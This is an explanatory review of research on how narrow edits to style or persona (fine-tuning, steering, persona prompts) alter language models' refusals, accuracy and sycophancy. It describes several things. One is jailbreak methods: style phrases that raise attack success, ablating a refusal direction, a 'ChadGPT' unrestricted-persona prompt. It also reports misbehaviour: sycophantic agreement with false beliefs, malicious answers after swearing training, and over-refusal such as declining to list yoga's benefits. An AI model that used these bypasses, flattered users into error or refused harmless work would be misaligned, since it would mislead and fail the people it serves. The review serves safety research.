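# How narrow changes to a language model's style or persona alter its safety behaviour

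## What is edited, what is measured, and why the cause is hard to name

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to answer people in the voice of a helpful assistant. The same training teaches it to decline some requests, such as one for help with a ransomware attack. Researchers who tried to change only how a model speaks, or who it says it is, have found that its refusals can change too, and sometimes the opinions it states and the advice it gives. Here, a narrow edit is any change aimed at one limited feature of a model's output. Most of the evidence comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. All of these are smaller or older than today's leading systems.

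### The default assistant persona

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing by many people. To predict how a forum argument continues, it helps to represent how each participant writes, what they believe and what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a pretrained model to an author who can write many characters, and calls those characters personas. A persona is the character a model presents as the speaker, with its traits, manner and self-description.

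A pretrained model has no fixed speaker. Developers get it to act as an assistant by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and having the model continue the assistant's part. In a second stage, post-training, they adjust the model to make these continuations more helpful, accurate and harmless. The result is the default persona, the assistant that answers unless someone asks for a different character. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic believe that post-training mostly selects and refines a character the model could already produce.

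Models' internal activity offers some evidence that the assistant persona grew out of material learned in pretraining. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity for each. The main line of variation ran from fantastical characters, such as a ghost or a bard, to sober ones, such as a reviewer or a consultant, and the default assistant sat almost at the sober end. The pretrained version of Gemma gave nearly the same lines of variation, but it was reading role-play written by the finished model, which weakens the evidence. When Lu and colleagues pushed the internal activity of two pretrained models towards the assistant end, the models' completions also shifted towards therapists, consultants and other helpful humans, which fits this explanation. Lu and colleagues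 conclude that post-training ties a model to the assistant persona only loosely.

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. Something outside any persona may also drive a model's behaviour, in which case even a full description of the assistant character would not explain all of it.

### Three ways to make a narrow edit

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. In one case that Marks and colleagues discuss, fine-tuning a model on archaic bird names led it to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s, even though the examples were not about the number of states.

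LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the edited model uses W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, then B and A together have 65,536 entries, about 0.4 percent of the almost 16.8 million in W. This small addition can still have a large effect because it acts on every token (a word or piece of a word) in every later conversation, whatever its subject.

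A system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation that tells the model how to behave, such as "You are a debugger", which Lu and colleagues used. It doesn't change the model's weights, and it stops applying when the conversation ends. A model can also adopt the assigned role only partly. When Qwen 3 32B was given the debugger prompt and then asked its name, it still replied that it was Qwen, a language model.

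Steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by strengthening the internal pattern linked to disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". This raised the share of replies with a disclaimer from 54 to 77 percent on prompts that invited the models to talk about themselves.

### Directions, steering and projecting out

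At each layer, and for each token, a model holds a long list of numbers, its activation, written h. In Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 entries. To find a direction, a researcher picks two contrasting sets of prompts, P and N, say harmful and harmless instructions, runs the model on both, and subtracts the averages:

v = (mean of h over P) − (mean of h over N)

Steering adds a multiple of this vector:

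h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Projecting out removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

Here v̂ is v rescaled to length 1, and h·v̂ measures how far h extends along it. If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), steering with α = 2 adds (2, 0), as it would for any h, and gives (5, 4). Projecting out sets the component of h along v to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, which gives (0, 4).

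The subtraction captures everything that differs on average between the two sets, including differences the researcher did not intend to measure. If the harmful prompts are also longer or ruder, v will include length and rudeness too.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models of that time and found, in each, one direction that largely controlled refusal. Projecting it out stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Researchers still use the method. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies both formulas to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

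Later work has identified several refusal directions instead of one. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of them was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Yet steering along any of the 11 raised refusals in much the same way. The main difference was whether the model stated a policy, asked for missing context or politely deflected. So even a direction extracted to study refusal also affects how the model words its response.

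### Discourse mode

Discourse mode here means the kind of speech a model produces, such as neutral explanation, first-person testimony or role-play. Linguists use the term for kinds of passage, and Carlota Smith's book *Modes of Discourse* lists five: narrative, description, report, information and argument. In *Introduction to the Discourse Modes*, Smith (2003) says that two sentences are enough to establish a mode. Her example is a magazine article on whales that moves from general facts to a man in his boat and back to facts.

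Language-processing researchers have used such categories to label text. *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024) marks Smith's modes in pupils' essays, and *Argument Collapse* (2026) sorts paragraphs of debate writing into categories such as narration, description and argumentation. Neither set of labels measures safety. Discourse mode is a working label when applied to the effects of narrow edits, not an established machine-learning measure, and its categories are looser than Smith's. It also differs from register, the level and flavour of language, since testimony can be formal or vulgar.

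Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, first without steering and then while steering it away from the assistant end of their axis. The model answered in three different modes. The mode labels in the table are not theirs.

| Condition | Reply | Discourse mode |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | A language model that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab developed in China | Neutral explanation |
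| Steered away from the assistant | "I was born in the vibrant city of São Paulo, Brazil" | First-person testimony |
| Steered further | "I am here to make sense of this world" | Theatrical role-play |

The replies in the table differ in more than mode. The first is true, the second is false and its speaker claims to be human, and the third is hard to follow. If the steered model then helped with something harmful, we could not tell from the table alone which of these changes mattered.

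### Four outcomes

Studies of narrow edits measure several things under the name of safety, and four of them need to stay apart.

The most familiar safety behaviour is refusing harmful requests. Over-refusal is declining harmless ones. Joad and colleagues define the refusal rate as the share of harmful prompts a model refuses, and the over-refusal rate as the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that declined everything would score 100 percent on both. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Gemma 7B, it declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga might be dangerous. In Joad and colleagues' experiments, the two rates rose together under steering, so a higher refusal rate alone is weak evidence that a model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

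A model can also produce harmful content in response to an innocent question, which is different from complying with a harmful request. A model could do either without the other. Emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed or harmful examples, mostly involves harmful responses to innocent questions.

The fourth outcome is what a model says about itself, including whether it has feelings, what it wants and how it would behave. These statements are weak evidence about the other three outcomes. Across nine evaluations, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly described AI assistants in general, and that first-person framing made the descriptions more favourable but no more specific to the model giving them. These statements are also easy to change. Maczan removed the chat template,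 the standard formatting that marks whose turn it is in a conversation, from eight open models of up to 9 billion parameters, leaving their weights unchanged. On prompts about the models themselves, disclaimers fell from 53 to 36 percent of replies, and claims of felt experience rose from 1 to 15 percent.

Scoring can blur these outcomes even where the definitions keep them separate. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona, and its refusals of harmful prompts fell from 97.4 to 1.6 percent. Only 42.2 percent of the steered model's replies were coherent and not refusals. Another 56.2 percent were degenerate, neither a refusal nor a usable answer, so the low refusal rate overstates how often the model helped.

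Word-matching can mistake a change in style for a change in refusal. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They added a separate classifier for harmful content because they knew the method had limits. Models also use "As an AI" when disclaiming feelings. An edit that only stopped a model from calling itself an AI could therefore lower its refusal score even if the model still declined the same requests in other words.

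### One edit, several changes

The cause is hard to name because no edit of this kind changes only one thing. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the broadest measurement of this in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*. They steered Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B on 11 behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Almost none of these behaviours concerns style. A judge model, a language model used to score other models' answers, then compared steered and unsteered replies on 15 features of discourse. Of 495 tests, one for each combination of model, behaviour and feature, 424 showed a significant shift. Replies became more ambiguous in 94 percent of the tests for ambiguity and more contradictory in 91 percent of those for contradiction. Formality and the use of evidence fell more often than they rose, and self-reference increased.

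Some of these results call for caution, because with up to a thousand questions per behaviour even a slight shift can reach statistical significance, and the judge agreed only moderately with a human annotator on most features. The rise in ambiguity and contradiction is harder to dismiss, since the shift was strongly in one direction in all three models. Adarsh and colleagues could also undo many of the shifts by adding a second vector. This returned a chosen feature to its unsteered level in 78 percent of cases, and the steered preference survived in about 93 percent of those cases. So wording and behaviour can be separated to some extent, at least one feature at a time. The study did not test whether restoring the wording would also restore refusals.

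*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites several studies in which steering one behaviour changed others, particularly safety-related ones. It reports disagreement over whether these effects can be inferred from overlap with safety directions. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tries to explain the effects by that overlap, and finds that steering vectors partly align with the refusal direction. If this alignment fully explains the effects, steering a trait alters refusal directly rather than through the persona.

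Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to be blunt and its refusal rate falls from 90 to 60 percent. The drop could have several causes. The apologetic phrases that usually open a refusal may have become unlikely, making the refusal itself less likely. The model may now be playing a ruder character who would not refuse. It may have learned to sound confident and lost its caution along with its hedges. It may have become less coherent, so that some of the missing refusals are noise. The edit may overlap with the refusal direction in the model's activations. Or bluntness may be irrelevant, and any further training would have had the same effect.

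A matched control is a comparison condition that differs from the edit only in the feature under test, so it can rule out a candidate on this list. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) includes one for the last candidate, further training as such. Training on emotional first-person replies shifted the beliefs that models stated, but the same training on neutral replies to the same situations did not reproduce the shift, so further training alone was not enough to explain it. For a blunt model that refuses less, the matched control would be the same training on the same answers, politely worded.

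## Training on format, register and tone while the content stays the same

Researchers have trained models on answers rewritten in a new style, aiming to keep the facts and advice the same. They have tried formats such as lists and poems, as well as swearing and warmth. Each time, the training also had side effects on the model, which differed between styles.

### Style phrases in harmful requests

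The work on format began with prompts. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, noticed that many harmful test requests combine a dangerous subject with a phrase that only asks for a format, such as "Create a list of" in "Create a list of chemical warfare agents". Mistral-Nemo, an open model, refused when given the subject alone but complied when the phrase was added.

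To find out how common this is, Xiao and colleagues took test requests from seven standard benchmarks and had GPT-4o cut each one down to its core, using only words already in it. They dropped the 4 percent of requests that had no style phrase to remove, which left 2,134 pairs of original and shortened requests. They tested both versions on 36 chat models from seven families, nearly all of them open, and GPT-4o judged the replies. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully.

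In 32 of the 36 models, this rate was higher with the style phrase than without it. It rose most in Mistral's models, and rose only slightly or fell in Llama and Gemma models. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted the effect. Scores from two other judge models, both built for safety scoring, mostly matched GPT-4o's, so the choice of judge probably doesn't explain the result.

The shortened requests are a bigger worry. A model given only the phrase "Kill a person" may answer vaguely because it hasn't been asked for anything. Some of the deleted words also affect meaning as well as style. One benchmark request is for detailed instructions for making dimethylmercury, a highly toxic compound, and the shortened version no longer asks for detail or instructions. If a model gives more harmful detail when asked for detail, it is responding to the content of the request rather than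 its style.

A smaller test by Xiao and colleagues avoids part of this problem. They prepared 50 harmful intents by hand and added the same six style phrases to each. Averaged over the 36 models, a request for Shakespearean English raised the attack success rate by 28.7 percentage points, a news story by 13.4 and a poem by 10.2. A legal document added 5.1 points, code 3.5 and a list, the paper's leading example, only 1.5. The baseline is still a bare phrase, but it is the same for all six styles, so the large differences between them can't come from the baseline.

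Xiao and colleagues looked for an explanation in attention, the weights that set how much a model draws on each earlier token. For the 35 models whose internals they could inspect, they subtracted the average attention on the harmful words from the average attention on the style words. Models with a larger difference tended to show a larger rise in attack success. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on the two measures and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.456.

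The correlation is moderate, and it probably reflects fewer than 35 independent cases. Mistral's models tend to rank high on both measures and Gemma's low, so differences between a few families could produce much of the correlation. It also disappeared on two of the seven benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether attention weights explain what a model does.

The instruction-tuning data for OLMo, one of the seven model families, is public. Style phrases that helped harmful requests succeed shared more word pairs with this data than phrases that did not help. A model trained to answer many harmless requests for lists may have learned that requests for lists are safe to answer.

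### Training on lists and poems

Xiao and colleagues tested this idea by training a model. They took 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and reduced each to its core request, such as "Explain the role of analytics in marketing". They then made versions that asked for a list or a poem, with the style phrase at the start or the end, and also kept the original instructions, whose wording varied. GPT-4o wrote a new answer for each version. The task is the same across versions, but the content of the answers differs somewhat, since a poem about marketing analytics will leave out much that an explanation would include.

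They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each styled set, updating all of its weights instead of using LoRA. They also varied whether style-free examples made up none, half or all of the training data. They then gave every trained model the 2,134 harmful requests in all six versions, and repeated the procedure three times.

The experiments crossed training styles, such as poems, with test styles to separate a general loss of safety from one tied to the training style. The attack success rate rose sharply when the harmful request came in the style of the training data, and much less otherwise, so the damage was mostly specific to that style. The rise became prominent after the first checkpoint, at about 400 examples, and mixing in more style-free examples removed most of it. Whether the style phrase came at the start or the end made little difference.

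The effect depends largely on whether a request matches the format used in training. A model trained on poems becomes easier to misuse when asked for a poem, so a safety test made up of plain requests could miss most of the damage.

The model seems to respond to being asked for a list, however the user phrases it, and not only to a fixed trigger phrase that switches refusal off. Xiao and colleagues trained on "Create a list to …" and then asked for harmful lists in other words. The attack success rate still rose significantly. It rose considerably less when the training and test requests shared opening words but did not both ask for a list.

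Every kind of harmless fine-tuning still raised the attack success rate somewhat in every test style, even styles that differed from the training data. Training on lists raised it most overall, and training on the original, varied instructions raised it least.

In a larger run with 10,000 examples per style, training on news stories raised Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate by 34.2 points on harmful requests for news stories but by only 0.8 points on the original benchmark requests. Training on legal documents was the one clear exception, because it caused a general loss of safety. The rate rose by 56.7 points on harmful requests for legal documents and by 52.3 points on the original requests. Xiao and colleagues do not explain why the two styles had such different effects.

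### The SafeStyle defence

If a model stops refusing in one style, training it on examples of refusal in that style might restore the behaviour. Xiao and colleagues propose a defence called SafeStyle, which rewrites 50 harmful requests with refusals in the style of the training data and mixes them into the 10,000 harmless examples. When the training data have many styles, GPT-4o extracts the style phrases, and SafeStyle adds a sample of the common ones to the safety examples.

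Xiao and colleagues compared SafeStyle with training without a defence and with five earlier methods, on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B. The most useful comparison is with the earlier method that adds safety examples in their ordinary, varied wording. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on harmful requests in the same style as the training data.

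| Training style | No safety examples | Safety examples in ordinary wording | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Ordinary safety examples worked about as well as matched ones for lists, but for poems they left a rise of 16.6 points, which the matched examples removed. This is further evidence that the damage is conditional. If training on poems had weakened refusal in general, refusals in any wording should have repaired it about equally well. The large drop for Shakespearean English has a simpler explanation. Before training, the model already complied with many harmful requests in that style, so it had more room to improve.

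SafeStyle gave the lowest attack success rate in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and training data, which covered the six styles and two public instruction sets. The exception was Gemma 3 12B trained on code. SafeStyle's lead was sometimes very small. On Dolly, one of the public sets, training alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate by 41.6 points. With ordinary safety examples, the rate ended 3.7 points below its level before training, and with SafeStyle it ended 4.5 points below. Matching the style of the safety examples to the training data seems to matter mainly when one style dominates that data.

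SafeStyle improved safety without a clear loss of quality. Models trained with it did roughly as well as models trained with the other defences when their answers to harmless requests were compared with GPT-4o's. Xiao and colleagues did not report over-refusal separately, but a model that often declined harmless requests would have done badly in this comparison.

### Swearing

Swearing, unlike a list, signals something about the speaker, and chat models mostly avoid it unless a user asks for it directly. Hunter (2025), in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, tested the effects of training a model to swear and, as far as possible, nothing else. It is an informal study of a single model, posted on the forum LessWrong.

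Hunter asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe topics drawn at random from Wikipedia article titles, then told a second model to rewrite the descriptions with frequent swear words but keep them accurate and helpful. The rewriting was unreliable, so two models checked each pair for hostility towards the reader, invented facts and derogatory remarks about people or places. About 2,000 rewrites passed both checks. Hunter read 30 of them and judged the quality satisfactory.

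Hunter fine-tuned one copy of the model on the profane descriptions and another on the plain ones. Both then answered open questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment, such as what the model would wish for if it could have one thing. These questions don't ask for anything harmful, so the answers don't measure refusal. One can't infer refusal from them either, since Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on insecure code typically still refuse explicit harmful requests even while they misbehave elsewhere.

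Scoring the answers was difficult. The usual method has a judge model rate how well an answer fits human values, from 0 to 100. The judge marked down answers that Hunter considered harmless but very profane. For example, when the user said they were bored, the trained model responded with an enthusiastic, foul-mouthed account of the Svalbard seed vault, and the judge gave it 10.

Hunter switched to another judge and told it that profanity was acceptable. The bias shrank but did not disappear. A reply that insulted the bored user while asking what was boring them still scored 0. The same problem could affect any study that uses a judge model to score a change in tone, because a ruder model may look more harmful than it is.

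Hunter therefore read the 75 answers that the new judge had rated worst. Only 10 were clearly malicious, and 2 more were selfish without being malicious. The model trained on plain descriptions produced no malicious answers. So the swearing had some harmful effect, but much less than the automatic scores suggested. The 10 answers don't give a rate of harmful behaviour, because Hunter chose the 75 for their low scores.

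Hunter thinks nearly everything the model said fitted a person who swears a lot. When asked for a wish, it demanded the FBI's file on The Doors. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often proposed left-wing policies well outside the mainstream, such as a global minimum wage and extreme redistribution of wealth. In one of the nastier answers, it asked the user to track down a woman who had left the speaker. This is unpleasant in a recognisably human way, which Hunter contrasts with the cartoonish villainy of models trained on insecure code.

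If this reading is right, training on a register also selected a character, with its opinions as well as its vocabulary. Hunter also raises a simpler possibility. Once a model has written a swear word, rough and aggressive continuations may become more likely, just as they are in human writing, without any lasting change of character. Hunter proposed testing this by cutting off a profane answer after its first swear word and letting the untrained model finish it, but had not run the test. If its continuations were just as aggressive, the swear words alone would be enough to explain the behaviour.

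The comparison between the two copies could also have been better controlled. The plain training set included descriptions whose profane versions had failed the checks, so the two sets differed in size and topics as well as in language. Hunter doubts that this matters in practice. The profane model was also less coherent, and some of its strange answers may come more from incoherence than from any persona.

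Hunter later claimed that swearing produces misalignment along its own internal direction. The claim appeared first in a short post, *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, and then in a draft paper, *Geometric structure of emergent misalignment*, which compares six fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Two learned bad medical advice from different research groups, and the other four learned risky financial advice, dangerous encouragement in sport, swearing and malicious behaviour.

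Hunter extracted a direction from each model. The two medical directions had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with each other, while the swearing direction had cosine similarities of −0.24 and −0.21 with them. The angle between the average of the two medical directions and the average of the swearing and malicious directions was 100.2 degrees, where 90 degrees means unrelated.

This is weak support for a separate mechanism. Apart from the medical pair, each direction comes from a single training run, and a commenter on the short post pointed out that runs can vary a good deal even when only the random seed differs. The draft's introduction also describes a dominant shared component, but its results contradict this. Adding Hunter's own directions to models trained on bad advice substantially raised the models' misalignment scores, which weakens the case for independence. Part of that rise could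 be an artefact, because the scores came from the same pipeline as the earlier experiment, in which the judge penalised swearing.

### Warmth

Developers train some models to be warm because people use them for advice and company. The largest study of this training is a preprint by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which *Nature* published in revised form as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

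Ibrahim and colleagues collected 1,617 real conversations, with 3,667 pairs of messages, and rewrote the assistant's side to sound warmer while aiming to keep the content. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. To check that the training had made the models warmer, they used GPT-2 to compute whether each answer was more probable after words such as "The friend said" than after "The stranger said". In the published version, human raters also found the trained models warmer.

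They then asked the original and the warm models questions with definite answers. The warm models' error rates were higher by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medical questions. The average increase was 7.4 points, and the original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average for plain questions.

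The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad alongside the question, and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

Ibrahim and colleagues also measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion even when it is false. They added a false belief to each question, for example by asking for the capital of France and suggesting it was London. On these questions, the warm models' error rates were 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

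Warm and original models refused at similar rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that Xiao and colleagues also used. Warmth training made the models worse advisers on ordinary questions, which can be harmful when the question is medical, without making them noticeably more willing to help with something dangerous.

Ibrahim and colleagues considered several other explanations for the errors. Warm models gave shorter answers, but the rise in errors was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests held steady, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A general loss of ability may therefore explain some of the rise in that model's errors.

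Their most important check was to train models to be cold instead of warm. They kept the same conversations and training settings but rewrote the answers to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The preprint did this with Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, and the published version added GPT-4o. Changes in the cold models' error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. Their error rates were consistently lower than those of the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of the test conditions.

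This rules out fine-tuning itself and the choice of conversations as the cause, but it doesn't identify which part of warmth is responsible. The rewritten answers expressed empathy, used informal language and words such as "we", and validated the user. A model trained on thousands of answers that validate people's feelings may also validate their beliefs. If so, an affectionate style without the validation might be harmless.

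Ibrahim and colleagues propose a broader explanation, that warm human writing also tends to avoid contradicting people and models learn both habits. The results fit either account. The researchers also concede that the warm and cold answers may differ in ways other than warmth.

Ibrahim and colleagues also put the same instructions for warmth into a system prompt, without fine-tuning. Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B also became less accurate, though the effect was weaker and less consistent than with fine-tuning. When the question included a false belief, errors rose by up to 14 points for the Qwen model and 12 for the Llama model.

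### Whether warmth or the training data weakens refusal

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that warmth training can also weaken refusal because of how people build the training data. In most empathetic conversations, the user is pleasant and the assistant goes along with them. A model trained on these gets no examples of an assistant that stays warm while holding to a limit. Cheung and Yang suggest making the user less agreeable (agreeableness is one of the "Big Five" personality traits) and pairing the user's blunt, sceptical messages with warm, calming answers.

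The first experiment compared existing datasets, each cut to 1,431 examples. The results suggest that empathy alone isn't decisive. Mistral-7B answered 60 percent of harmful requests before training, 88 percent after training on EmpatheticDialogues, a set of emotional conversations, and 44 percent after training on ESConv, a set of emotional support conversations. But the two datasets differ in much more than how agreeable their users are.

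The second experiment is better matched because every version starts from the same collection of real chats. The table shows the percentage of 300 harmful requests that each model answered.

| Training data | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 38.0 | 95.7 | 40.3 | 60.7 |
| Warm answers | 51.7 | 56.3 | 49.0 | 36.0 |
| Blunt users, original answers | 18.0 | 22.3 | 35.7 | 32.3 |
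| Blunt users, warm and calming answers | 42.3 | 27.7 | 41.3 | 26.7 |

Training on warm answers raised the rate in SmolLM3-3B and Qwen2.5-7B but lowered it in the other two models, so the first two rows do not show that warmth weakens refusal in general. Llama-3.1-8B answered almost everything before training, so it had few refusals to lose. Even in the two models where the rate rose, warmth may not be the cause. Fine-tuning on the original chats might have had the same effect, and Cheung and Yang did not train a model on them for comparison.

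Their full method, in the last row, gave lower rates than ordinary warmth training in all four models, though SmolLM3-3B and Qwen2.5-7B still had slightly higher rates than their untrained versions. On this test, only the Llama-3.1-8B result is significant after Cheung and Yang's correction for multiple comparisons. They acknowledge a circularity, because they also used that model in the pilot study where they chose low agreeableness from ten candidate personality profiles.

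On a second set of requests, which included attempts to trick the model, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 37.7 percent after training with the full method, compared with 32.1 percent after ordinary warmth training. The paper's text nevertheless describes an improvement in all four models.

A more basic problem with crediting the blunt user messages is that the full method and the ordinary warmth condition also differ in the assistant's manner and in the presence of a safety instruction. The full method's instructions for rewriting the answers ask for a warm and calm tone, but they also tell the rewriting model to refuse harmful requests when needed and to avoid agreeing with unsafe or manipulative framing. The instructions for ordinary warmth include no safety instruction. Cheung and Yang describe the source data as free of harmful prompts and explicit refusals, which limits how much the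 safety instruction could do, but a fair test would include it in both conditions.

The third row of the table avoids this problem because the answers there are the original ones. Changing only the user's messages lowered the rate below the untrained model's in all four cases, which suggests that the user's manner in the training data can affect refusal. This result doesn't show whether warmth is safe, because these models did not become consistently warmer.

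The scoring adds more uncertainty. Cheung and Yang identified refusals by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but training for warmth changes how often and why a model says it is sorry. They also report that the same untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 40 percent of the requests on the same benchmark in two experiments and 51 percent in the third. This unexplained 11-point gap is larger than several of the effects in the table.

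Some of the apparent safety may also be unhelpfulness. In one printed conversation about a security tool, the model trained with the full method opened each of its five replies with nearly the same general description, whatever the user asked. It never gave the harmful answer, but it also stopped answering the harmless questions. Cheung and Yang did not measure over-refusal.

A third experiment used 1,000 mental-health conversations. All four models again answered a smaller share of harmful requests after the full method than after ordinary warmth training, although Qwen2.5-7B still answered 66 percent, up from 51 percent before training.

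Cheung and Yang suggest that ordinary warmth training links warmth and compliance inside the model, and that blunt users weaken the link. Their measurements of the model's internal directions for warmth and compliance give this little support. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.846 before training, 0.029 after ordinary warmth training and 0.026 after the full method. Ordinary training therefore separated the directions almost completely, whereas the explanation requires it to link them.

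Together, the experiments make it plausible that some warm training data are safer than others. They do not show that low agreeableness explains the difference, or that warmth weakened refusal.

### Breadth, size and quality of control

Training on a format had the largest measured effect, with rises of 13 to 57 points in Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests in the matching style. It was also the narrowest effect, apart from the legal documents. Training for warmth had a smaller effect, 7 to 12 points, but it affected people who asked ordinary questions. Training on swearing seems to have changed the widest range of behaviour, including opinions, wishes and manners, but most of those changes were harmless and Hunter's data give no usable rate. The percentages for format and warmth measure different failures, so the larger number does not necessarily mean more harm in practice.

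Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth study has the best control for attributing a change to tone, because they also trained three models on the same conversations in the opposite tone. Xiao and colleagues' grid of training and test styles better shows where an effect appears, but they used only one model, and the answers changed along with the style. Hunter had a plain-language comparison but only one training run of each kind. Cheung and Yang changed too many things at once for their main comparison to isolate a cause.

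These results do not support a general rule that changing a model's style weakens its safety. Training Llama-3.1-8B on lists made it more willing to answer harmful requests, while training it to be warm left its refusal rate about the same but made its answers less accurate. Part of this difference may come from the tests, because Ibrahim and colleagues measured refusal with standard requests, and Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that such requests can miss damage that appears only in the trained style. Testing the warm models with harmful requests from a sad or affectionate user would show whether they still refuse in that setting.

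## Assigning the model a character by prompt or by training

Hunter's swearing model appeared to take on a character that nobody had asked for. Developers and users also assign characters on purpose, such as tutors, film villains and machines that claim to be conscious. They can describe the character in a prompt or fine-tune the model on things the character might say.

### What a persona prompt changes

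A persona prompt leaves the weights alone and changes the text that the model continues. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write the model's reply in round t of a conversation as

rₜ = f(p, hₜ₋₁, uₜ; θ)

Assigning a character by prompt changes only the persona prompt, not the model's weights. The character can fade as the conversation grows, because after a hundred rounds a one-paragraph description may be followed by tens of thousands of tokens that have little to do with it. A later instruction from the user can also conflict with the description and override it.

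### A safety monitor and some experts

Some personas make a model refuse more often. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) prepared twelve persona prompts, each in three lengths. Eight described experts in fields such as mathematics, coding and writing. The other four described a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful persona and a compliant one.

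They tested the safety monitor on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, some of them built to trick the model. Qwen2.5-7B refused 53.2 percent with no system prompt and 70.9 percent with the longest version of the safety monitor. The shortest version raised refusals by 8.9 points, half as much. In one example, the request was itself a persona prompt, which told the model to play "ChadGPT", a character free of all restrictions. The model played along without the safety monitor but refused with it.

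A second comparison by Hu and colleagues makes it unlikely that just any added text would have had this effect. The table gives refusal rates on JailbreakBench, in percent. The last column is for the persona matched to the task, presumably the safety monitor.

| Model | Default | Average over 12 personas | Matched persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.7 | 53.2 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.0 | 17.7 | 29.1 |
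| Mistral-7B | 68.4 | 65.2 | 68.4 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On average, the twelve personas did not raise refusal rates in any model, so the effect depends on what the persona description says, not just on having one. The last two models were trained to reason using output from DeepSeek's R1. According to Hu and colleagues, that training included no safety examples and destroyed the models' earlier tendency to refuse. If so, a prompt can strengthen a behaviour the model still has but can't restore one that training has erased.

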